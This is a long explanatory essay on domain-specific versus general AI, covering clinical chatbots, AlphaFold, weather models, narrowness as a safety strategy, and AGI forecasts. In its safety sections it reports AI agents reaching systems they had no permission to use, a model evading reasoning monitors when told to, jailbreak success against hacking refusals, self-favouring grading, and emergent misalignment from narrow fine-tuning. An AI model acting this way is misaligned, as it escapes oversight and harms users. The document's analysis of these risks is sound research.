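| OpenEvidence users' questions | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Same questions, counting only "much better" as a win | +9.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −12.6 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

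OpenEvidence also came first on the other four measures. Its lead on accuracy came mostly from slight preferences, as the middle row shows. Answer length mattered too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit on accuracy disappeared in the few where it wrote the longer one.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the survey. But none of the researchers works for the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin than doctors with one.

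Each kind of system therefore did better on questions from its own users. A doctor who has both tools may take quick questions to one and literature searches to the other, so neither set of questions represents everything doctors ask. Oermann said in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions and that the questions in the second study were far longer.

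The questions can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because both groups also used HealthBench. GPT-5.2 beat OpenEvidence by 25 points when AI models graded the answers, but doctors who compared answers directly preferred OpenEvidence to a newer GPT. Some of the disagreement must come from the grading, or from changes to the products between the studies. Feng and colleagues also had the general models grade the same pairs as the doctors, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which lends some support to Bonis's complaint.

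An independent test in July 2026 is better evidence for the clinical tools. ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford doctors, built the NOHARM benchmark from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It measures how often a system's advice could seriously harm the patient. Palmer reports that all four clinical tools made severe errors less often than any of the general models, in 2.9–5.4% of cases against 8.9–24.6%. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

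Before the final test, ARISE had shown companies their results from an earlier round and published its grading rubric and some sample cases. The companies could therefore have adjusted their tools, although Palmer reports no sign that any did. Despite that possibility, NOHARM is the clearest 2026 case of specialised products beating general models in an independent comparison.

OpenEvidence's newest claim is weaker. In September 2026 it announced Darwin, a model for difficult cases, which correctly answered all 660 multiple-choice questions in the company's own MedQA test. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Darwin got two more questions right than Claude and six more than GPT. OpenEvidence ran the test itself. Two months earlier its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had said he would give researchers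 access only if they didn't use multiple-choice benchmarks or tests whose answers some models had memorised.

It's also unclear how specialised these products are, because their makers don't publish the underlying models or how they trained them. Clinical tools usually work by retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in guidelines and journals and a language model writes an answer from them. If the language model is a general one, the product is a general model with access to medical sources, and its success is no evidence that a specialist model can lead. It isn't settled which kind of product is better in medicine, and even a clear win for OpenEvidence might not show whether specialist models are better than general ones.

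### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is a much clearer case of a specialist that leads. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. It first collects the sequences of related proteins from other species. If the amino acid at position 20 tends to change whenever the one at position 85 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold learned to turn many such correlations into three-dimensional coordinates by training on roughly 170,000 known structures.

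In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists consider a score of around 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers removed some of the geometric rules built into AlphaFold 2. That fits the distinction that Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues draw between knowledge of a domain and focus on it.

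Weather forecasting is a similar case. The traditional method simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of past weather instead. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later its successor GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, beat the equivalent European forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures.

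Specialist models in both domains are compared with an older scientific method, since no person could do either task unaided. General language models hardly compete. The weather model GraphCast takes in more than 200 values for each of about a million points on the globe, or some 235 million numbers. Written as text, one state of the atmosphere would take up hundreds of millions of tokens.

A general model can still use these specialists as tools. A model asked to look for a drug could send a protein's sequence to AlphaFold and then reason about the predicted structure. The ability to predict structures would remain in the narrow system, but anyone with the general model could use it.

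### Why specialists win some domains

Proteins and medicine differ most clearly in the form of their data. Medical knowledge exists largely as text, and general models have already been trained on a great deal of it. They have also been trained on text about insurance, family life and statistics, which helps with medical questions. Vishwanath and colleagues suspect that larger training sets and faster development at the big AI companies outweigh the benefits of later specialisation. Training on novels and legal judgments helps a model much less with atmospheric pressure or atomic coordinates, so a developer loses little by training a weather model only on weather data.

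Specialist models also benefit when a problem has exact structure. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, and the weather at one point over the next few hours depends mainly on conditions nearby. A developer can build such facts into a model or its training, so the model doesn't have to learn them from scratch.

But exact structure isn't enough to keep a specialist model ahead. Mathematics has more exact structure than any other field, yet general models caught up with AlphaProof, a specialist, within about a year and have since saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier. Mathematicians write their ideas down, so a language model can learn from them. Whether a specialist stays ahead therefore seems to depend more on the form of the data than on the structure of the problem.

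A specialist can also be the better choice because it costs less to run, even if it is no more accurate than its rivals. Forecasters run the same forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge. If each run takes a minute on one chip, they can do thousands. A chess engine that runs on a phone has a similar advantage. Running cost matters less in a hospital, where a few dollars for a better answer to a hard case is cheap compared with a scan.

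A specialist model can cover a broad field and still have these advantages. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) trained on over a million hours of weather and climate data, and its developers then tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms. It is a general model of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans, but it can't generate text. Specialists like this could master a whole science without gaining the abilities that most worry people about general superintelligence.

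### Whether the advantage of a medical layer lasts

In text-based fields, most specialist products add a layer of prompts, retrieval or coordination to a language model. Experience with prompting suggests that better models can make such a layer unnecessary. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques that lets a general model match or beat models tuned for medicine on standard tests. It shows the model solved examples similar to the question, has it write out its reasoning, and combines its answers from several attempts, each with the options in a different order.

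Medprompt's developers at Microsoft, who had used it with GPT-4, tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. This newer model had been trained to reason at length before answering. With a plain prompt, it beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding solved examples to the prompt lowered its score. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that o1-preview's median score on five cases about how to treat patients was 86%, against 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with conventional resources. Five cases is a very small sample, but adding a medical layer to GPT-4 could not easily have closed a gap that large.

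MAI-DxO fits this pattern less neatly, because it removed about a fifth of GPT-5's errors on the journal cases but more than half of those made by the newer GPT-5.5. A layer can still help a strong model that approaches a task badly without instructions. Customising a model may help for the same reason. *GastroGPT* describes a gastroenterology model that experts rated 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, against 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. The model was particularly strong at asking for more of the patient's history, but its lead was smaller in choosing diagnostic tests.

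A specialist model's lead also depends on how quickly its maker can tune each new general model. Suppose general models' error rate halves every year, and a medical company needs six months to tune one, which removes 30% of its errors. During those six months, the newest general model's error rate falls by 29%, so the specialist is about level with it at launch and behind a month later. If the company can instead tune each new model within days, its error rate stays almost 30% lower than the newest general model's for as long as tuning still removes 30% of the errors.

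A specialist's advantage from retrieval should last longer than its advantage from prompting, because a model can't infer what a guideline published yesterday contains, however well it reasons. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), one reviewer complained that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini invented things so often that every answer needed checking. The reviewers found OpenEvidence most helpful where published studies existed. General models can now search the web, and could do so in the test that OpenEvidence won. The specialist can still keep an advantage by having a better-chosen library, perhaps with journals that aren't free to read, until a general model's developer pays for the same journals.

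Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence, a specialist product, and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. If this division works for other doctors too, specialist products have a lasting role as reference works. Superhuman diagnosis would then be more likely to come from general models, because it depends on the tricky cases.

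### What a tuned model keeps

A general model trained further for one domain falls between a specialist and a general model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* finds that most medically tuned models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma, which often ranked second. As the paper notes, this doesn't show that tuning fails, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

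A fair test compares each tuned model with the model it started from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues did this in 2024 for a group of openly available medical models. When the prompt included three solved examples, the tuned model did better in 12% of comparisons on medical questions, did worse in 38%, and statistically tied in the rest. Developers had often reported larger gains, partly because they chose prompts that suited their own model. The results cover small and medium-sized models from 2024 and may not apply to a leading model tuned by its own maker.

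Tuning can also damage abilities outside the domain. Training on medical cases changes parameters that the model also uses for arithmetic or French, and nothing in the new data corrects a decline in either. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing general material into the training, or by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small added set, as the Princeton group did with QwQ-Med-3.

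In a 2024 study, Dan Biderman and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models on code and mathematics, either by changing all the parameters or by training only a small added set. Models with the small added set generally learned less of the new subject but kept more of their ability in common-sense reasoning and other tasks outside that subject. A developer who wants the strongest specialist therefore has a reason to change all the parameters and accept some forgetting.

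But forgetting isn't a dependable way to make a model narrow. It usually weakens other abilities without removing them, and developers don't choose which ones it weakens. If a hospital uses the added-parameter method, the original model stays intact, so anyone with access to the files can switch off the medical part and recover the general model.

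## Whether a narrower system is easier to keep safe

Suleyman writes that a series of domain-specific superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one would. Alignment means making a system pursue what people intend, and containment means limiting what it can do, whatever it pursues. He admits that nobody has a reassuring answer to either challenge for a general superintelligence. Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) reports that he used the term "anti-goal" for a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts without human oversight.

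In one passage of his essay, he claims that domain-specific AI brings all the benefits of science without the uncontrollable risks. Near the end, he only hopes that it "can avoid some of the risks", which is much easier to defend.

### What narrow limits make easier

Software that rates breast scans as low or high risk can do harm only by giving a wrong rating. An assistant with an email account and a credit card can also do harm by sending a message or spending money, and nobody can list in advance all the ways this could go wrong.

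The scan software is also easier to test. Suppose testers run it on 100,000 past scans and never see a particular dangerous fault, such as attaching a rating to the wrong patient. They can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 similar scans, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. This estimate applies only to scans like the ones they tested. For an assistant that accepts any request, testers can't draw up a representative sample.

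Limited autonomy adds another protection. If the software only advises a radiologist, a wrong rating harms the patient only when the radiologist accepts it.

### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, gives the fullest version of this idea. It proposes that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task, instead of one agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler's standard example is a translation service, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Translating well might require deep knowledge of chemistry or history, but it doesn't require making plans for the world.

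Drexler would therefore limit a system's task and leave its knowledge broad. He describes several ways to enforce the limit:

- Developers can withhold information. A system that has never seen a piece of information, and can't infer it from what it has seen, can't use it.
- They can keep development separate from use, so that the product doesn't change itself and testers can examine it before release.
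- They can have independently built systems check each other's proposals.
- They can watch which other services a system calls on. A food-production planner that asks for help with making poisons should set off an alarm.

Drexler also expects competition to help. He argues that if computing costs money, developers will strip out abilities that a task doesn't need, just as race car designers give up passenger space to make the car faster.

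Drexler applies his proposal to cancer research. Another researcher had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that no single system needs to do the whole job. Separate services, none with the goal of curing cancer, could model cells, design experiments and compare funding proposals, while people supervise the trials, as the law already requires.

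This is a good answer to the kidnapping scenario, but the expectation about competition has held up poorly. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. General language models now translate, plan routes and diagnose illnesses, because training on broad text produces all these abilities together. Removing the abilities a system doesn't need would often cost a developer more than leaving them in.

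Drexler writes that AI services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general agents, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He also warns that services could help criminals, that companies could use them to build addictive products, and that many services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

### Domains that are dangerous in themselves

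Limiting a system to one domain doesn't help much if the domain is designing diseases. Sotos, who considers narrow "savant" software a more urgent threat than superintelligence, argues that the danger comes from what an intelligence can control. A superintelligence that couldn't move anything or communicate would harm nobody. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services, which killed a million people in two years.

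By this reasoning, a malicious person with savant software for biology could cause a catastrophe without a superintelligence. Sotos adds that the savant software must come first, since a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology too. But that definition implies only that the software comes no later than superintelligence, because the skill could first appear inside a general model.

He tries to put numbers on the risk. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each independently has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until somebody does it is

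T = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, T is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P to the group would shorten T by only 28 days.

That result depends on giving the superintelligence the same P as a person. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. Adding it to a world that already has 3,000 dangerous people would cut T from 231 years to about 13. He responds that this would be like giving 50,000 people the ability to end civilisation, which he thinks the spread of biotechnology will do sooner.

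All these inputs are guesses, but the formula shows why a narrow system can be dangerous without goals or autonomy. If software raised the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000, T would fall from 231 years to 23, even if the software only answered questions.

Cybersecurity provided a real example in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the rating and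 the restrictions that came with it.

OpenAI thinks this hacking skill could cause serious harm if criminals use the model or if the model takes actions that nobody authorised. AI agents already took such actions during tests in 2026, when they reached outside systems they had no permission to use. A specialist model with the same skill and no other abilities would be just as useful to a criminal.

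Suleyman can reply that developers should choose safer domains. His own list includes medicine and clean energy, and a medical system with no knowledge of hacking can't help anyone hack a bank. The reply works well for reading scans but less well for medicine as a whole, because knowledge of how microbes cause disease can be used to treat a disease or spread one. Anyone who makes a safety claim about "medicine" needs to specify which tasks it covers, just as they would for a claim of superhuman performance.

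Sotos prefers to protect the dangerous equipment itself. The United States has spent decades building safeguards against unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and these work against any kind of intruder. His approach is sensible whether or not AI is narrow, but it has to cover every laboratory and computer network that could be used to do great damage.

### AI research is also a domain

A system that only does AI research is domain-specific, but its results could speed up progress in every other domain. The intelligence explosion Good described requires only the ability to do AI research.

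Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks, including AI research, and that each improvement will make the next one easier. He finds this partly reassuring because no single agent has to rewrite itself. One tool could propose a design and another could test it, much as teams of researchers do now. These jobs can be bounded, such as designing an image classifier by Friday with a fixed computing budget.

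Restricting a research system to one domain doesn't restrict what people can do with its results. Drexler concedes that good AI-development services would make it easier to build the general agents he wants to avoid, and he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it.

Faster research also gives companies more reason to skip safety testing. Suppose designing a new model takes 12 months and testing it takes three. If each generation halves the design time but testing still takes three months, designing the fifth generation takes about three weeks. Testing then takes 80% of the total time, and a company that skips it can finish the model five times as fast.

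Drexler replies by separating basic research from products. People could let AI improve algorithms quickly, then test each application carefully before anyone uses it. This would work if a model could do harm only after its release, but OpenAI no longer assumes that. It says the risk of unauthorised action applies to internal development as well as to released products, and in 2026 it paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Developers therefore need to control the systems that build the products as well as test the products themselves.

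### Customers reward autonomy

Safety researchers often distinguish between tools and agents. Both may work out the best action, but a tool shows it to a person, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. If developers built only tools, people would still make every decision.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that having people check an AI's work won't last. His economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a medical visit takes 20 minutes, and AI does everything instantly except a five-minute check by the doctor. The clinic can then see four times as many patients, but a better AI won't raise that number further unless the clinic removes the doctor's check.

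People may also stop adding anything useful. For some years, a chess player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone by choosing among the computer's suggestions. Gwern dates the end of this advantage to about 2007, when such teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to think about a problem, will outperform one that can't. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should never do worse. The argument is persuasive about learning, but many of the choices it covers are harmless. A medical model that decides which scan to study next has some agency in his sense, but it still can't prescribe a drug.

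Drexler replies that the strength of the economic argument depends on how quickly a decision must be made. He accepts that computers will take over missile defence and high-speed trading, where a person's delay can mean defeat. For slower decisions, he points out that a system able to make an excellent choice can also offer a person several excellent options. Most treatment decisions leave time for a person to choose. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, and both are common in medicine.

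Having a doctor approve an AI system's advice protects patients only if the doctor checks it carefully. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor catches 80% of the errors, 1% of patients get the wrong advice. After months of seeing the system be right, the doctor may start to skim. If she then catches only 20% of the errors, 4% of patients get the wrong advice, even though a doctor still approves every decision.

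The market has so far moved in the direction Gwern predicted. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to Astra's safety documentation. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, and the company describes them as "built to handle everything". The page *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

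How narrow a system is doesn't determine how autonomously it acts. A trading program can be narrow and still act entirely alone, and a general model can be limited to answering questions. Suleyman promises both a narrow domain and "real restrictions on autonomy", but the restrictions would make a general system safer too. A company could drop those restrictions under pressure from customers and still truthfully call its product domain-specific.

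### Restricting a general model

Many products for a single domain run on a general model, which retains its other abilities even when the product restricts their use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. A hospital that wanted only Astra's medical skill would still be using a model that can attack computer networks, and would depend on OpenAI's safeguards to prevent that use.

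Those safeguards have improved but are incomplete. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It also reserves the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

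The evidence on unauthorised action is mixed. OpenAI tested whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. All these results come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

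A hospital can contain a general model more firmly by restricting its output. If the software accepts only a choice from a fixed list of diseases, the model can't send an email or give instructions for building a weapon, whatever its other capabilities. The same restriction also blocks questions for the patient and explanations of the model's reasoning, so it has to be loosened as the product takes on more of a doctor's job.

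### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training on one task can also make a general model less safe on other tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

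The researchers also asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers contained seriously objectionable content, such as praise for Nazi ideology or a claim that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o never produced such content. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

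Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Secretly giving someone flawed code is what a malicious assistant would do, and the training may strengthen malicious behaviour in general.

The effect extends beyond code. Betley and colleagues report that another group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, and found misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Most such experiments use AI-generated data. One that used incorrect answers written by people also produced broad misalignment, but the affected models often became incoherent, so some of the change may have been general damage to the models.

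A company could miss misaligned answers if it tested its model only on medical questions. Betley and colleagues found that a model can behave well until a particular word appears in the request. Misaligned answers also became more common when a question had the same format as the training data. Developers therefore need to test a tuned model outside its domain, which removes part of the advantage of a narrow task.

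Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining, harmless-looking numbers could still make it misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this misalignment to a pattern in the model's internal activity that exists before the extra training and is shared across four unrelated domains. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the extra training produced rates of up to 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more domains made the misalignment worse.

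Simpler remedies have done less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how fast the model learned, but found no strong case in which it learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. But they could predict which questions a model would later answer badly from its internal activity before training, which might help testers decide where to look.

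The experiments may also exaggerate the danger because they train models only on bad examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who consider this an unrealistic substitute for how companies train models and recommend mixing in harmless data.

In the largest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight openly available models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the domain of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not scored on medical questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same questions, and those versions showed almost no misalignment.

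That result is good news for Suleyman, because it indicates that the bad answers cause the harm rather than narrow training itself. A company that trains a model on carefully checked medical cases has much less to fear than one that uses unchecked records. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance may have affected individual results.

They also criticise how earlier studies measured the effect. Some used fewer than ten questions, and the rates depended on which AI model graded the answers and what score counted as misaligned. The figures of 20% and 50% show the effect occurred in those tests, but they don't predict how often a commercial product would misbehave. Two models with similar overall rates can also have quite different faults. Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to Domingues and colleagues, existing remedies reduce the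 effect without removing it, and some only hide it from standard tests.

### Which kind of narrowness makes a system safer

A system can be narrow in its training, its ability or its permitted use, and the arguments for safety depend on different kinds:

| Argument for safety | Narrowness it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't do harm outside its domain | In ability | AlphaFold, Stockfish, GraphCast |
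| Testers can cover most of what it will do | In ability, or in use if strict limits apply to inputs and outputs | The same systems, and software that rates breast scans |
| A person can stop a bad decision | In permitted use | Breast-scan software that advises radiologists, MAI-DxO in its planned hospital trial |

Narrow training supports these arguments only when it produces narrow ability, as it did for AlphaFold. Tuning a general model rarely narrows its abilities, and bad training data can make the model less safe.

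Suleyman's best example, MAI-DxO, runs on general models and is narrow only in its permitted use. Its safety therefore depends on what the hospital lets it do and how well its safeguards work. In the planned trial, doctors will treat patients without relying on its advice, but that protection will disappear if hospitals later let the system order tests or prescribe drugs.

Suleyman also promises an AI companion. It would need broad ability and broad permission to act, so Microsoft would have to make it safe by some means other than narrowness.

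## How the forecast date depends on the definition

Three dates that seem to conflict could all be right, because they refer to different tasks. Alex Turner's remark that AI is already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, which NDTV reported in October 2026, was about solving mathematical problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave a date of 2028 for programming. An expert panel gave a date of 2050 for AGI, by which it meant AI that can do every kind of office job.

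### What each forecaster is predicting

The 2050 date comes from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It can cost no more than five times as much as the person. A system that surpassed every programmer, lawyer and accountant but not the best psychotherapists might still not qualify.

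The panel also had to predict when most of its own members will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after somebody builds it. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, chose 2050 as the median date. Under the same assumption, the experts' forecast reaches 75% by 2065. For someone with exactly these views, the overall probability would not pass 50% until about 2057, because it includes the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100.

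The same experts gave a much earlier date for a narrower event. They saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI. Each group gave both dates in the same survey, about 20 years apart, so differences in forecasters or evidence can't explain the gap.

Kokotajlo's forecast is also about software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could meet this definition while its engineers still do some things better than AI.

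In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 (twice normal speed) to 19 (20 times), which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 times, as in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. Changing the estimate of the present speed-up affects the date more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and starting from that figure, the same calculation gives 2030. The group's forecasts all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it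 down.

On 26 July 2026, the public forecasting website Metaculus listed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car from instructions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that Metaculus's definition is too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind and AI might do remote jobs before it can meet the definition. It also argues that the definition is too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights.

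Forecasts for a single named domain are rarer and often vaguer, as with Suleyman's "next few years" for medicine. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a more specific one in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, where the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, on which OpenAI announced a result in September 2026. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the forced version, in which an external force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force under certain conditions. If the proof holds up and meets those conditions, the forecast event may have happened 14 years before 2040.

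Some forecasts became more urgent in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". He probably changed his mind rather than his definition, since his group's scenarios put automated coding before the explosion. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

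The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

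| Forecast made by | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, October 2026 | AI is "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics | already |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Turner, October 2026 | superintelligence | possibly October 2027 to April 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
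| Expert panel, spring 2026 | eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

The dates in the table also differ because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Turner thinks superintelligence could come more than 20 years before the panel's date for AGI, even though superintelligence demands at least as much as AGI does under the panel's definition.

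The experts' 2030 date for eight-hour tasks also looks late if recent trends continue. In May 2026, METR's chart showed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaching 80% success on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length doubles every four months, it will pass eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

### What higher reliability does to the date

METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It fits a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%. Both measure task difficulty, not how long the model works.

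Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. The difference in dates follows in three steps:

1. The ratio of the horizons is 16/3.1 ≈ 5.2.
2. This is log₂ 5.2 ≈ 2.4 doublings.
3. At four months per doubling, 2.4 doublings take about 9.5 months.

The forecast date for AI completing 16-hour tasks is at least nine months later if the definition requires 80% success instead of 50%.

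The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons both keep doubling every four months. METR has found similar trends for the two. The delay is a minimum because 16 hours is a lower bound on the 50% horizon. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours, the delay would be almost 12 months. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which would reduce the minimum delay to eight months.

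A hospital would want far more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, but its curve allows a rough estimate. On that curve, the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. Going from even odds to 4 to 1 (80%) takes 2.4 halvings of the task length. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 (99%) takes ln 99/ln 4 ≈ 3.3 times as many, or about 7.8.

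| Success rate | Task length for Mythos Preview | Delay compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | – |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 9 months |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | 15 months |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 31 months |

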